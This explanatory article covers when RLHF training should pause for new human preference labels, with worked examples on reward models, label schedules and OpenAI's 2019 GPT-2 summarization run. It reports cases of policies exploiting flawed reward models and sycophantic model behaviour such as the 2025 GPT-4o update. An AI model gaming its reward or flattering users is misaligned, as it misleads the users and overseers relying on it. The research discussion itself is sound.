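# When a training run should pause to ask humans for more feedback

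## What it means for a training run to ask for more feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a machine learning model on tasks that people can judge but cannot easily define, such as writing a good summary or giving a helpful answer. People compare a limited number of the model's outputs. A second model learns from their choices to predict which outputs people prefer, and its predictions serve as the score in a much longer stretch of automated training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought the method to modern deep learning with Atari games and simulated robots, where people judged less than 1% of what the learning program did. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) credits the method with the success of ChatGPT, and developers of large language models still use it alongside newer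 methods.

The score saves human effort, but it is a prediction based on outputs that people judged early on. The model keeps changing during training and produces outputs that nobody has judged, so the predictions may eventually become unreliable. Someone must then decide whether to continue training, stop, or collect more human judgments. A training run "asks" for feedback when engineers, or a rule in their software, send new outputs to human judges. Training may pause until the judgments arrive.

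### One cycle of feedback and training

Researchers call the model in training the policy, a rule that gives a probability to every possible output for a given input. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied the method at OpenAI to short summaries of Reddit posts. Their policy began as a language model that already imitated human-written summaries. For each post, the system drew two summaries from sources that included the current policy and its starting version. A paid labeler read the post and picked the better summary. Each choice is a label, and a request for a label is a query. The team released a dataset of 64,832 labels.

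The labels train the reward model, a second language model with an extra layer that turns a post and a summary into a single number. What links those numbers to human choices is a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model. If summaries A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, then

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. The difference is 1, so the formula gives a 0.73 probability that a labeler picks A. Fitting the reward model means lowering its loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the labeler's choice. If the labeler picks A, the loss is 0.31 and the fit pushes the two scores slightly further apart. If the labeler picks B, the loss is 1.31 and the fit pulls them together nearly three times as strongly. Scores of 102 and 101 would also give 0.73, because the formula uses only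 the difference between scores. The fit includes only differences between outputs that someone compared, and the formula doesn't determine the score of an output unlike any of them.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, which runs without human involvement. The policy writes summaries, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring summaries become more likely. This stage is far larger than the labeling. In an earlier OpenAI project, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used at most 60,000 labels and ran the policy for 2 million episodes, or more than thirty machine-scored outputs for every human label.

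The policy does not maximize the reward model's score alone. For an input $x$ and an output $y$, the usual training objective is the average of

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference policy (usually the one that training started from) and $\beta$ is a number that the engineers choose. If training has made some summary ten times as likely as it was under the reference policy, the logarithm is 2.3. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the value that Ziegler and colleagues used for news articles, that summary loses 0.23 from its score. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own outputs is the KL divergence (for Kullback and Leibler), which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference. Its unit is the nat, and it is zero when the two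 policies are identical. The whole subtracted term is therefore the KL penalty. Stiennon and colleagues give it two purposes: it keeps the policy from settling on a single kind of output, and it discourages outputs too different from those the reward model saw while it was learning.

When this stage ends, the team can start a second round by drawing new outputs from the changed policy, paying people to label them, refitting the reward model and training again.

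### Why the scores stop being reliable

Two things go wrong as training continues. The first is that the policy starts producing outputs unlike the ones people labeled. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, defines the resulting reward-model generalization gap as the mismatch between how well a reward model predicts preferences on the kind of outputs people labeled and how well it does so on the optimized policy's outputs. The standard example is length. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) imagine a set of labeled answers in which the longer one is always better. A reward model fitted to them will keep giving higher scores to longer answers, even past the length where extra words add nothing. In other experiments, they had seen optimized policies write very long answers to questions that needed short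 ones. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) documents a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies.

The other problem is selection, which would arise even if the policy's outputs stayed similar to those the reward model was trained on. Every reward model scores some outputs too high and others too low. Training favors high-scoring outputs, so it favors those scored too high. Gao and colleagues work out the simplest case, in which the score equals the true value plus independent, normally distributed noise. If the noise varies as much as the true value does, only half of any gain in score reflects a gain in true value.

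The training objective magnifies such errors. Lambert derives that the policy that maximizes it multiplies the reference probability of each output by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. With $\beta = 0.1$ again, an output that the reward model overrates by 0.5 becomes $e^{5}$, or about 148, times more likely than it should be relative to a correctly scored output. Real runs move toward this optimum without reaching it.

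Selection on simple noise makes progress slower than it looks, but it cannot by itself make the policy worse, because true quality still rises by part of the measured gain. Gao and colleagues argue that a fall in true quality must have another cause, which they think is mostly the policy moving outside the range in which the reward model was trained.

The proxy reward is the score that training maximizes. The true reward is what the people giving feedback are meant to represent, and nobody fully observes it in real training. Typically, both rise at first, then the true reward levels off and declines while the proxy reward keeps rising. Training past the true reward's peak is called overoptimization. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, where a model does well on examples it has seen but badly on new ones. An overoptimized policy has become better at earning the proxy reward on both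 old and new inputs, but the proxy reward is a flawed measure of the true reward.

Stiennon and colleagues tested this pattern with human labelers. They trained a series of policies against one early reward model, some lightly and some heavily, and had labelers compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. Light training improved the summaries, but further training made them worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences. Gao and colleagues later measured such curves in far more detail, using a simulated labeler. The proxy reward, the one number always visible during training, rises both before and after the peak in quality, so the people running the training can't use it to tell that the peak has passed.

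Not every run gets that far. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports training a small language model against an automated judge on questions with known answers, so all 25,600 answers in each run could be checked. The judge's average reward never rose above the policy's true accuracy, and the gap between them stayed flat to the end. Pausing for new labels would have helped very little there. Lambert, however, calls overoptimization "fundamental and unavoidable" wherever the reward comes from a learned model. The two positions can be reconciled because the runs were short next to the 2 million episodes of the 2019 project, and right and wrong answers leave less room for exploiting the judge than summaries do. Still, the case shows that a change in the policy doesn't by itself mean the reward model is failing.

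*Controllable AI* (2026) notes that the KL penalty limits how far the policy drifts but does not fix a reward that is out of date or that the policy can exploit. A strong penalty also limits real improvement along with the false kind. New labels provide information about the policy's current outputs, which the penalty does not.

### When to ask, how many labels, and which outputs

A team with a label budget (a fixed number of labels, or a fixed sum to spend on them) has to decide when to ask for labels, how many to request each time, and which outputs to show people.

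The crudest schedule is offline collection, in which people supply every label before the policy starts to train. In online collection, labels arrive continually while the policy trains, and the team repeatedly refits the reward model. In batched collection, which falls between the two, the team gathers a set of labels, freezes the reward model, and trains the policy before gathering the next set. Ziegler and colleagues tried offline and online collection and then recommended batched collection, which Stiennon and colleagues later adopted.

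Most studies favor collecting more feedback during training. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) summarizes evidence that methods that keep generating new preference data significantly outperform those that rely on a fixed set. According to *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), the advantage grows as feedback is collected more often, but the team must also train new models more often, and the computing eventually becomes a burden. The advantage also depends on the task. Ziegler's team found that labels gathered during training worked better than the same number gathered at the start for summarization, but not for continuing stories in a cheerful or descriptive style.

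The timing of labels matters as well as their number, because people can only judge outputs that already exist. Labels collected on the first day describe that day's policy, however many there are. On-policy labels, which judge the current policy's outputs, become available only as training proceeds. A team that collects all its labels early therefore gets a good reward model for a policy that will soon change, while one that holds most of them back starts with a poor reward model and may train the policy in a bad direction before the rest arrive. Christiano and colleagues faced this choice in 2017 and spread their labels over training, with more early and fewer later.

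Collecting more labels brings diminishing returns. Stiennon and colleagues fitted reward models to between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons and found that each doubling of the data raised accuracy by only about 1.1%. They measured accuracy on held-out comparisons from the same dataset, so labels on the outputs of a much-changed policy might add more.

Choosing which outputs to show people is a large subject of its own, which statisticians call active learning. Well-chosen queries may be as useful as a larger number of random ones, so a run may need fewer of them. The signal used to choose them can also be used to decide whether to ask at all. Christiano's team trained an ensemble of several reward models for the same task and queried the pairs of clips on which the models disagreed most. The results were mixed, and on some tasks this method did worse than picking pairs at random.

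### The costs on each side

Fees are the most visible cost of asking for feedback, and Lambert treats a contract of about $500,000 as a smaller one, but time may matter more. He describes vendors who deliver labels in weekly batches over perhaps six weeks, and who need bookings weeks ahead for skills in demand, such as mathematics and coding. While the labelers work, the team can hold the policy still, which leaves expensive computers idle or frees them for other jobs. Or it can continue training, which moves the policy away from the outputs the labelers are judging. Under such contracts, a team can hardly pause for feedback on the day trouble appears unless it has already reserved labelers.

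Collecting more feedback also requires work to make sure the labels are good. Stiennon and colleagues trained their labelers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and kept checking their choices. The training set took thousands of labeler hours and much of the researchers' own time. Fast collection makes checking harder. In Ziegler's online system, by the time the vendor had identified a poor labeler, the reward model might already have been trained on some of that person's answers.

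Not asking for more feedback also has risks. The policy may peak partway through training and then get worse, which wastes the computing done after the peak. Reinforcement learning on Stiennon's larger model took about 320 GPU-days, or one graphics processor running for most of a year. A bad policy can also reach the public. Lambert gives the example of an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o in April 2025, after which the model agreed with users' grandiose claims about themselves. He notes that preference data which overweights supportive answers can reinforce such behavior.

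Some learned behavior is hard to undo. A policy in reinforcement learning learns only from outputs it produces, so once it has stopped producing a good kind of output, it can't learn that the output would now score well. Christiano and colleagues fitted their Atari reward model to an initial set of labels before the policy began to learn, to reduce the risk of "irreversibly learning a bad policy". Lambert makes a related point about finished chatbots, which can be much harder to change than a model fresh from its first training on general text. Training can return to a saved copy of the policy, but only if someone knows which copy was good. The proxy reward can't determine this, so humans have to judge, which requires at least a few labels.

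### Simulated labelers

To compare ways of scheduling labels, a researcher would ideally run the same training many times and know the true reward at every step. Most budgets can't cover this with human labelers, because estimating preferences accurately at even one point in training takes a great many labels. Most experiments therefore replace the human with a gold reward model, a large reward model whose scores are defined as the true reward. Gao and colleagues used one with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to label 100,000 pairs of outputs. They fitted smaller reward models to those labels, trained policies against the smaller models, and used the large one to measure the true reward whenever they liked.

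A simulated labeler is more consistent than people. Gao's gold model always labels the output with the higher gold score as better, however small the margin. The researchers on the summarization project agreed with one another only 73% of the time, and with their labelers 77%. Christiano's team used both kinds of labeler on the same simulated robot tasks. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient, except on one task where people did better. A real run is therefore likely to need more labels than a simulated one.

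Bias is harder to correct for. Human labelers take shortcuts, and a policy can learn to exploit those shortcuts. A gold model's scores have no such bias because they define what is wanted, and Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work. They also mention that reward models may resemble one another. If the gold model shares a blind spot with the small model that learned from it, a policy can exploit both, and the true reward will not appear to fall.

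A gold model also doesn't tire. Lambert lists it as an open question whether hours of repetitive labeling change a person's preferences, so the size of the error from ignoring fatigue is still unknown. Ignoring delay has a clearer effect. Because a gold model answers at once, pausing adds no waiting time, and an experimenter can ask a thousand times as easily as once. For a team whose labels come in weekly batches, a schedule that does best in simulation by asking often may require labels more frequently than any vendor could supply them.

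## Label schedules in Atari and simulated robot tasks

A team can avoid waiting for labelers by running labeling and training at the same time, as Christiano and colleagues did in 2017. Their software had three processes. One played the game or moved the simulated robot, and trained the policy on the current reward model's scores. Another picked pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and sent them to a contractor, who took three to five seconds to compare an average pair. The third kept refitting the reward model to the answers received so far. The team still had to decide how fast labels should arrive, but didn't have to decide when to pause training.

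### A label rate that falls during training

Every run began with labels on a policy that acted at random. In the Atari games these made up 500 of 5,500 comparisons, and in the robot tasks a quarter of the total, or 175 in a run with 700 labels. After that the rate fell. After $T$ frames of an Atari run, it was roughly proportional to

$$\frac{5{,}000{,}000}{T + 5{,}000{,}000}$$

so labelers answered half as many queries per frame at 5 million frames as at the start, and a tenth as many at 45 million. The robot tasks used the same formula with 2 million in place of 5 million. Ziegler and colleagues later used a quadratic schedule for their language models.

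The Atari reward model learned only from the latest 3,000 labels, so by the end of a 5,500-label run it was no longer training on the oldest 2,500, including all those from the random policy. The team did this to give enough weight to new labels, which might cover behavior that the old ones did not.

Real contractors followed the curve only loosely because they worked at uneven rates. The team suspected that bursts of labeling left too many labels on a narrow range of situations, and gave this as one possible reason human labels did slightly worse than simulated ones on most of the games.

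To test whether labels had to arrive during training, Christiano and colleagues ran a version that collected every label at the beginning, using a simulated labeler. It performed poorly. In Pong, a table tennis game in which a player scores when the opponent misses the ball, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of shots. They explain that the reward model had captured only part of the true reward, because the policy later reached situations that the first labels did not cover. In Pong, a likely reason is that a random player misses often and rarely scores, so a reward model trained on labels of its play could learn that missing is bad without learning much about winning.

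This experiment is good evidence against collecting all the labels first, but it doesn't show whether a falling rate is better than a constant or rising one. The team also didn't have much reason to economize on labels. It estimated that computing for an Atari run cost about $25, and that 5,000 labels took about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage.

### Even, decreasing and increasing schedules

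*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a set of benchmark tasks for this kind of training, compared different rates. It used PEBBLE, an algorithm by several of the same researchers, which trains the policy for a fixed number of steps, pauses for a feedback session, refits the reward model and continues. *RIME* (2024), which ran PEBBLE with human labelers, describes a program that saves pairs of clips and then stops until someone enters their preferences. The labelers also had to wait while the policy trained and the program prepared the next clips.

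PEBBLE has two features that should make it less sensitive to the timing of labels. Before the first feedback session, the policy explores as many different situations as it can without any reward from people, so the first clips show more than random movement. PEBBLE also stores past experience and rescores all of it whenever the reward model changes, so the policy can learn from old behavior with corrected scores. This limits the damage from a poor early reward model.

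On the benchmark's two walking tasks, a budget of 2,000 labels was split into ten sessions of 200. On its two robot-arm tasks, sessions were smaller and far more frequent, with a budget of 10,000 labels split into 200 sessions of 50. Lee and colleagues compared this even schedule with a decreasing one, modeled on the 2017 experiments, and an increasing one, keeping the total number of labels the same. The decreasing schedule began with sessions twice the even size and the increasing schedule with sessions half that size, so if the even size was 200 labels, they would start at 400 and 100. A simulated labeler that never made mistakes answered the queries, and the team ran each schedule ten times.

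Neither alternative brought a big gain in most tasks, and the researchers judged both less effective than the even schedule. They suggested, but did not test, an adaptive schedule, perhaps using meta-gradients, a technique that adjusts a training setting by estimating how a small change to it would affect later performance.

The result covers only moderate changes in timing, since none of the schedules used nearly all the labels at the start or saved most of them for the end. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, give some idea of what a larger change might do. They cut PEBBLE's label budget, which made labeling stop partway through training. Halving the budget from 1,000 labels to 500 lowered the average success rate from 94% to 86% on closing a window and from 100% to 80% on closing a door. On a sweeping task,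 a cut from 10,000 to 5,000 made no difference. Results varied widely across the five runs, and the runs where labeling stopped early also had fewer labels, so the effect of timing alone could be smaller.

The choice of queries seems to matter more than moderate changes in their timing. *SENIOR* (2025), a method for picking clips and guiding exploration, reached nearly 100% success at locking a door with 250 labels, while the other methods tested needed 1,000 or more.

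### Why a constant rate favors early behavior

An even schedule still gives early behavior more chances to be labeled than late behavior if labelers compare clips from the whole run. Bewley and Lecue (2022) calculate the size of this difference in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*. Their system stores each episode (one complete attempt at the task) and asks people to compare pairs of stored episodes. A pair from early in the run can be chosen in any later batch of queries, while a pair that includes the last episode can be chosen in only one batch.

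Suppose a run has six episodes and a budget of 30 labels, and people compare pairs of episodes after every two episodes. At a constant rate, they give ten labels each time. After two episodes there is only one possible pair, which gets all ten labels. After four episodes there are six pairs, which get an average of 1.67 labels each from the next ten. After six episodes there are 15 pairs, which get an average of 0.67 each from the last ten. On average, the first pair ends up with about 12.3 labels and the newest pairs with about 0.7 each.

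| Batch | New pairs | Labels at a constant rate | Final labels per new pair | Labels at a rising rate | Final labels per new pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 12.3 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 2.3 | 10 | 2 |
| 3 | 9 | 10 | 0.7 | 18 | 2 |

In a longer run of $n$ episodes, with labels after each one, the expected number of labels for a pair is proportional to

$$\frac{n}{m-1} - 1$$

where $m$ is the number of the later episode in the pair. With 100 episodes, a pair completed at episode 11 gets nine times as many labels as one completed at episode 51.

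Bewley and Lecue correct this with two rules. Each batch of queries includes only pairs with at least one episode from the newest batch, and its size is proportional to the number of such pairs. If each batch adds $f$ episodes, there are $bf$ episodes after batch $b$, which form $bf(bf-1)$ pairs if we count each pair in both orders. Subtracting the pairs that already existed leaves $f^2(2b-1) - f$ new ones. Out of a total budget of $k$ labels, batch $b$ should therefore get

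$$k_b = k \, \frac{f^2(2b-1) - f}{n(n-1)}$$

For the second batch in the small example, this is $30 \times (4 \times 3 - 2)/30$, or 10 labels. In one setting from the actual experiments, with 600 labels, 100 episodes and batches of ten episodes, the first batch gets 5 labels and the last gets 115. About three quarters of the budget goes to the second half of the labeling period.

This is much steeper than the increasing schedule in *B-Pref*, which began at half the even size. Here the first batch is about a twelfth of the even size, so the *B-Pref* result doesn't rule out the steeper schedule. But the derivation shows only how to cover all pairs equally, which may not be the best use of labels. A comparison between two early failures might be less informative for the reward model than one between two late near-successes. Bewley and Lecue use equal coverage only as a baseline, and then favor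 episodes whose estimated quality is high or uncertain. The problem also disappears if labelers see only the newest behavior, because old pairs get no more labels.

### What early and late labels contribute

The argument for collecting labels early is that they steer exploration. If a poor reward model trains the policy toward bad behavior, the next clips will show more of that behavior, and people will have little good behavior to choose from.

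However, early clips may give labelers little to judge. Lee and colleagues note that a random policy's behavior is neither varied nor coherent, so a teacher can't convey much by comparing its attempts. *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model* (2024) reports this problem with a language model as the labeler. The system asked about each pair twice, with the order swapped, and kept the label only if both answers favored the same attempt. Early in training, the language model had trouble telling the attempts apart and gave many unfounded answers. Discarding these made reward training more efficient.

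A better starting policy makes early labels more useful. PEBBLE gets one through its practice phase. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) gets one by combining comparisons with expert demonstrations, which did better than pure imitation on seven of nine games.

Late labels cover the behavior that the team will keep. Bewley and Lecue found problems when labeling stopped early. One of them labeled episodes during training, with a budget of about an hour's work. In one task, the policy had to land a small spacecraft. Labeling ended after 100 of 200 episodes, and the reward model stayed fixed from then on. The policy scored well on the learned reward, but its true reward gradually fell. The reward model had learned to reward being close to the ground at any speed, so the policy came down fast and crashed. The same problem occurred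 in a maze task, where the area of high reward extended past the food that the policy was meant to reach, and the policy sometimes stopped just short of the food.

The researchers then repeated both runs with the same number of labels spread over more of the training (190 of 200 episodes for the lander and 300 of 400 for the maze). This time the lander's reward model penalized fast descents, and true reward did not drop late in training in either task. The maze result is more convincing because the lander had only ten episodes left in which a drop could appear. However, each condition had only one run, and an author did the labeling. Both versions used the rising schedule, so the experiment supports labeling until late in training but does not show which labeling rate is best.

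A fixed label budget must therefore include enough early labels to get the policy learning in a useful direction, and some labels on its behavior late in training. The *B-Pref* result suggests that the exact split matters less than having both, at least for an algorithm as robust as PEBBLE.

A team may also want longer gaps between sessions when labelers are unreliable. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022) found that people made mistakes and often saw no difference between the clips on which its reward models disagreed most. It therefore trained its policies for longer between sessions to try to gather more data on the current policy.

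### Schedules that adapt to the run

An adaptive schedule uses what has happened so far in training to determine when to request labels. Some algorithms, such as the one in *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (2023), request a label only when they cannot confidently predict which of two attempts people would prefer. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) applies a similar idea to whole batches. Its algorithm collects unlabeled pairs of attempts and requests labels once the new pairs would raise its measure of information about the reward by a set factor. The measure grows fastest when new pairs differ in ways that earlier ones did not.

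In the simplest case, with one feature to learn about, equally informative pairs and a factor of two, each batch has to be about as large as all the earlier ones together. A run with 1,000 pairs then needs about ten batches, and the pauses become rarer as training continues. On a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, the algorithm did about as well as training on the true reward. A version that also chose the most informative pairs used far fewer labels than asking in every round. But the experiment didn't test the same number of batches at fixed intervals, so it doesn't show that the adaptive timing helped. The method also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and learning such a reward is much simpler than learning to judge a summary.

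*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) compares types of feedback by minutes of human time rather than number of queries, because some queries take longer to answer than others. An adaptive schedule that asks only the hard queries might therefore cut human time by a smaller percentage than it cuts queries.

*Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muraleedharan and Anamika, 2025) provides the most direct test of adaptive timing. A simulated robot arm learned to pick up a cube and could ask a simulated expert for the right action. It asked when its performance had dropped by more than a set amount or had not improved for a set number of steps, then waited a while before asking again. At the end of training, it succeeded every time, with about half as many queries as an arm that always asked.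 An arm that had no help succeeded 61% of the time.

Asking at random moments worked just as well, with slightly fewer queries. The researchers attributed this to the simplicity of the task, in which help was about equally useful at many moments. Random asking at a fixed probability is an even schedule on average, so this agrees with the *B-Pref* result. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) uses the same random rule in a theoretical algorithm and still obtains good guarantees on regret, the reward lost by not always acting as well as possible.

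The rule of asking for labels when progress stalls would also be hard to use in RLHF. The robot arm had a true measure of progress, such as its distance from the cube. A team training against a reward model usually has only the proxy reward, which may keep rising while the true reward falls, so a team following the rule could fail to ask for labels when it needs them.

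## OpenAI's 2019 language model run that waited for labels

In their 2019 experiments at OpenAI, Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, to continue stories in a given style and to summarize Reddit posts and news articles. The training program paused whenever too few labels had arrived, rather than when progress stalled. This kept labeling from falling behind the policy's training. On the summarization tasks, however, labelers rewarded the wrong thing, and new labels could not correct that.

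### How the pause worked

Labelers saw four outputs for the same input and picked the best, which spread the effort of reading the input over more outputs. A formula set the number of labels the team wanted before training episode $n$, where an episode is one scored output:

$$l(n) = N_0 + (N - N_0)\left(1 - \left(1 - \frac{n}{N_\pi}\right)^2\right)$$

Here $N_0$ is the number of labels collected before the policy starts to train, $N$ is the total for the run, and $N_\pi$ is the number of episodes (2 million). Training paused before episode $n$ if fewer than $l(n)$ labels had arrived, and resumed once there were $l(n)$.

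A hypothetical run starts with 10,000 labels and ends with 60,000. Halfway through, $n/N_\pi$ is one half and the squared term is one quarter, so $10{,}000 + 50{,}000 \times 0.75 = 47{,}500$ labels are due.

| Episodes completed | Labels due | Episodes per new label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 20 |
| 500,000 | 31,875 | 27 |
| 1,000,000 | 47,500 | 40 |
| 1,500,000 | 56,875 | 80 |
| 2,000,000 | 60,000 | no more labels due |

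The label rate falls in a straight line to zero, whereas the 2017 Atari schedule slowed down without ever quite stopping.

Training would have paused constantly if the program had requested labels only when they were due. The program therefore kept its total requests at least 1,000 ahead of $l(n)$, so that labelers always had work waiting. This made the labels only slightly older. At the start of the example, 1,000 labels correspond to 20,000 episodes, so about 1% of the run would pass between the policy writing the outputs and their label coming due. *How to Label 1M Data Points/Week* (2019), by Scale AI, which supplied the labelers, gives a speed of about 5,000 labels an hour. At that speed, the 50,000 later labels would take ten hours, and the policy could not finish training sooner.

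The team trained the reward model before the first episode and retrained it 19 more times, at evenly spaced values of $l(n)$. Each time, training started again from the original language model and made one pass through all the labels collected so far. If the example run retrained after every 2,500 new labels, the first retraining would come after about 51,000 episodes and the last after about 1.55 million. The policy would then train against a fixed reward model for the remaining 450,000 episodes.

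At a constant rate, the program sent labelers validation queries containing two outputs from the starting model and two from the current policy. The share of choices that went to the policy's outputs gave a running estimate of its progress. The program also added these validation labels to the reward model's training data. Another 5% of queries went to five labelers each, to measure how often they agreed.

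None of this affected the pause, which depended only on the label count. The program would stop if labels were late and continue if they were on time, regardless of how well the reward model was working.

### Labels during training against labels at the start

Setting $N_0$ equal to $N$ makes the same program collect labels offline, so the team could compare the two methods with the same number of labels.

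Ziegler and colleagues found no clear difference between the online and offline policies on the style tasks. The policy continued a short excerpt from a book, and labelers picked the most positive and happy continuation in one task and the most vividly descriptive in the other. With 5,000 labels each, the online and offline policies tied at 50% on the first task, and the online policy won 52% to 48% on the second. Each result came from 1,024 excerpts, with three labelers voting on each, so the small lead could easily be chance. Increasing the offline labels to 20,000 barely helped. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that these tasks need very little data, since earlier work had shown that language models can learn to recognize sentiment from a few labeled examples. The KL penalty may also have helped, because the team adjusted it to hold the policies at 10 and 6 nats from the starting model.

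Labelers preferred summaries from the policy trained with online data collection to those from the offline policy, with 60,000 labels used to train each. On Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset), they preferred the online policy 71% of the time according to the paper's introduction but 64% according to its table of human evaluations, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. On news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, the figure in the table is 65%. The researchers also read the summaries themselves and found that the offline policy's were often inaccurate.

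These figures are less certain than the number of comparisons suggests, because repeating whole training runs with human labelers was too expensive. On ROUGE, an automatic score for how much a summary's wording overlaps with a human-written one, online collection led by about 3 points on the news articles and only about 0.1 on the Reddit posts. The team warned that the 3-point lead could be "largely noise" from differences between runs.

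The human evaluations were erratic too. On the Reddit posts, a policy trained with 60,000 online labels beat one trained with 15,000 in 79% of comparisons, but beat one trained with 30,000 in only 40%. Since doubling the labels appeared to make the policy that much worse, a 64% win for online collection isn't conclusive. Online collection probably does have a real advantage, because it had similar wins on two datasets and the researchers' own interpretation supports it, but the size of the advantage is unclear.

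### Why the summaries turned into copies

The online policies trained with 60,000 labels had mostly learned to copy. They took whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. They were selective about what they copied. For example, the news policy began its summary with the article's first three words 78% of the time, but only 1% of the time when those words included a colon, as in "Fully charged:".

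Labelers preferred the policy's copied summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles. But a simple program that copied the first three sentences beat the trained policy 55% to 45% on Reddit posts and 60% to 40% on news.

Copying did have an advantage, because a copied sentence is usually true to its source and the instructions told labelers to mark down summaries containing information that wasn't in the text. The instructions did not tell them to mark down copying. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset and found that 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries were accurate, compared with 6 of each for the starting model.

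Labelers preferred copies to the human-written summaries, even though the researchers considered the human-written ones accurate and better at conveying the overall message. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't explain the preference. *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), an OpenAI blog post about the project, says that labelers wanted to work fast, and they could do so by following the rule "if the summary copies, then select it."

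The agreement rates fit this explanation. Two people choosing at random among four outputs would agree 25% of the time. On the happy-story task, labelers agreed with the researchers 44% of the time and with one another 38% of the time. But on the Reddit summaries, they agreed with the researchers 38% of the time and with one another 46% of the time. A habit shared by the labelers but not the researchers would produce this pattern, although the rates involving researchers have a margin of error of about five points.

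The follow-up project by Stiennon and colleagues partly supports the labelers' choices on news articles. Its more carefully trained labelers also preferred an article's first three sentences to the human-written summary. The researchers looked at 20 cases where the preference was strong and found that 13 of the human-written summaries left out a key point and 10 included information that wasn't in the article. They concluded that the labelers' choices were reasonable. The human-written summaries probably came from highlights on the news sites, often written for readers who had already seen the headline.

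On the Reddit posts, however, the 2019 labelers had preferred a copy of the first three sentences to the human-written summary 97% of the time, while the new labelers rated simple copying poorly. The comparison isn't exact, because the two projects used different selections of posts and different length limits, but it is strong evidence that the 2019 labels were at fault.

Continual collection made the problem harder to notice. Scale AI normally had several people work on each item, held finished batches back while it learned more about each labeler's reliability, and had doubtful items labeled again. It could do none of this because OpenAI needed answers within 30 minutes, so Scale AI returned each label after one person had answered. Instead, it mixed the real questions with benchmark questions on which several trusted labelers had nearly all agreed.

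Benchmark questions can expose a shortcut if someone knows to look for it. In the descriptive-writing task, Scale AI noticed that quality had dipped and that labelers were spending less time on each question. The right answer to a benchmark question was usually the longest one, so a labeler who always picked the longest could pass and earn more than an honest labeler. Scale AI fixed this by adding benchmark questions where the longest answer was wrong.

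The same method was poorly suited to catching the copying habit. If the trusted labelers also favored copies, the benchmarks would have rewarded other labelers for favoring them too. The benchmarks also used outputs from the starting model, and Ziegler and colleagues note that they became distinguishable from real queries as the policy changed. A labeler could then, in principle, answer the benchmarks carefully and rush the rest. The validation comparisons didn't help either, because the same workforce judged them. Training looked extremely successful in the final evaluation on Reddit posts, where labelers chose the trained policy over the starting model 96% of the time.

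### Out-of-date reward models and wrong labels

A reward model is out of date when people labeled its training examples correctly but the policy now produces outputs unlike those examples. Labels are wrong when the labelers' choices don't match the preferences they are meant to represent. Either problem can make the true reward fall while the proxy reward rises, but pausing to collect more of the same labels helps only with an out-of-date reward model.

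The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends collecting data repeatedly when the policy produces unusual outputs, using calibration tasks and audits when labelers' standards change over time, and controlling for length in evaluations to address a bias toward long answers.

More labels fix random mistakes, which tend to cancel out, but not mistakes that all lean the same way. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) make this point in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, where they discuss whether stress changes labelers' judgments. Suppose careful readers would choose a rewritten summary over a copied one 60% of the time, but hurried labelers choose it only 40% of the time. With 100 labels, the measured share has a standard error of about 5 points. With 10,000, the error shrinks to half a point, and the reward model has almost certainly learned the wrong preference.

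Training can magnify a bias in labelers' choices. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyze models that agree with users' false beliefs. They prove that optimization makes a behavior more common when outputs that show it have a higher average exponential weight (the $e^{r/\beta}$ factor in the optimal policy) than outputs that don't. They also work out when labelers' bias produces this difference.

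On news articles, the starting model copied about 8% of its sentences and the trained policy about 98%. The same arithmetic shows that a modest preference for copying in the reward model could have produced an increase of about this size. If every summary were one sentence long, the reward model scored every copy 0.6 higher than every other summary, and the policy reached the optimum for $\beta = 0.1$, the value used for news, training would multiply the ratio of copies to other summaries by $e^{6}$, or about 400. That would raise the share of copies from 8% to 97%. An advantage of 0.6 is modest because Ziegler and colleagues scaled the reward model so that its scores on the starting model's outputs had a standard deviation of one.

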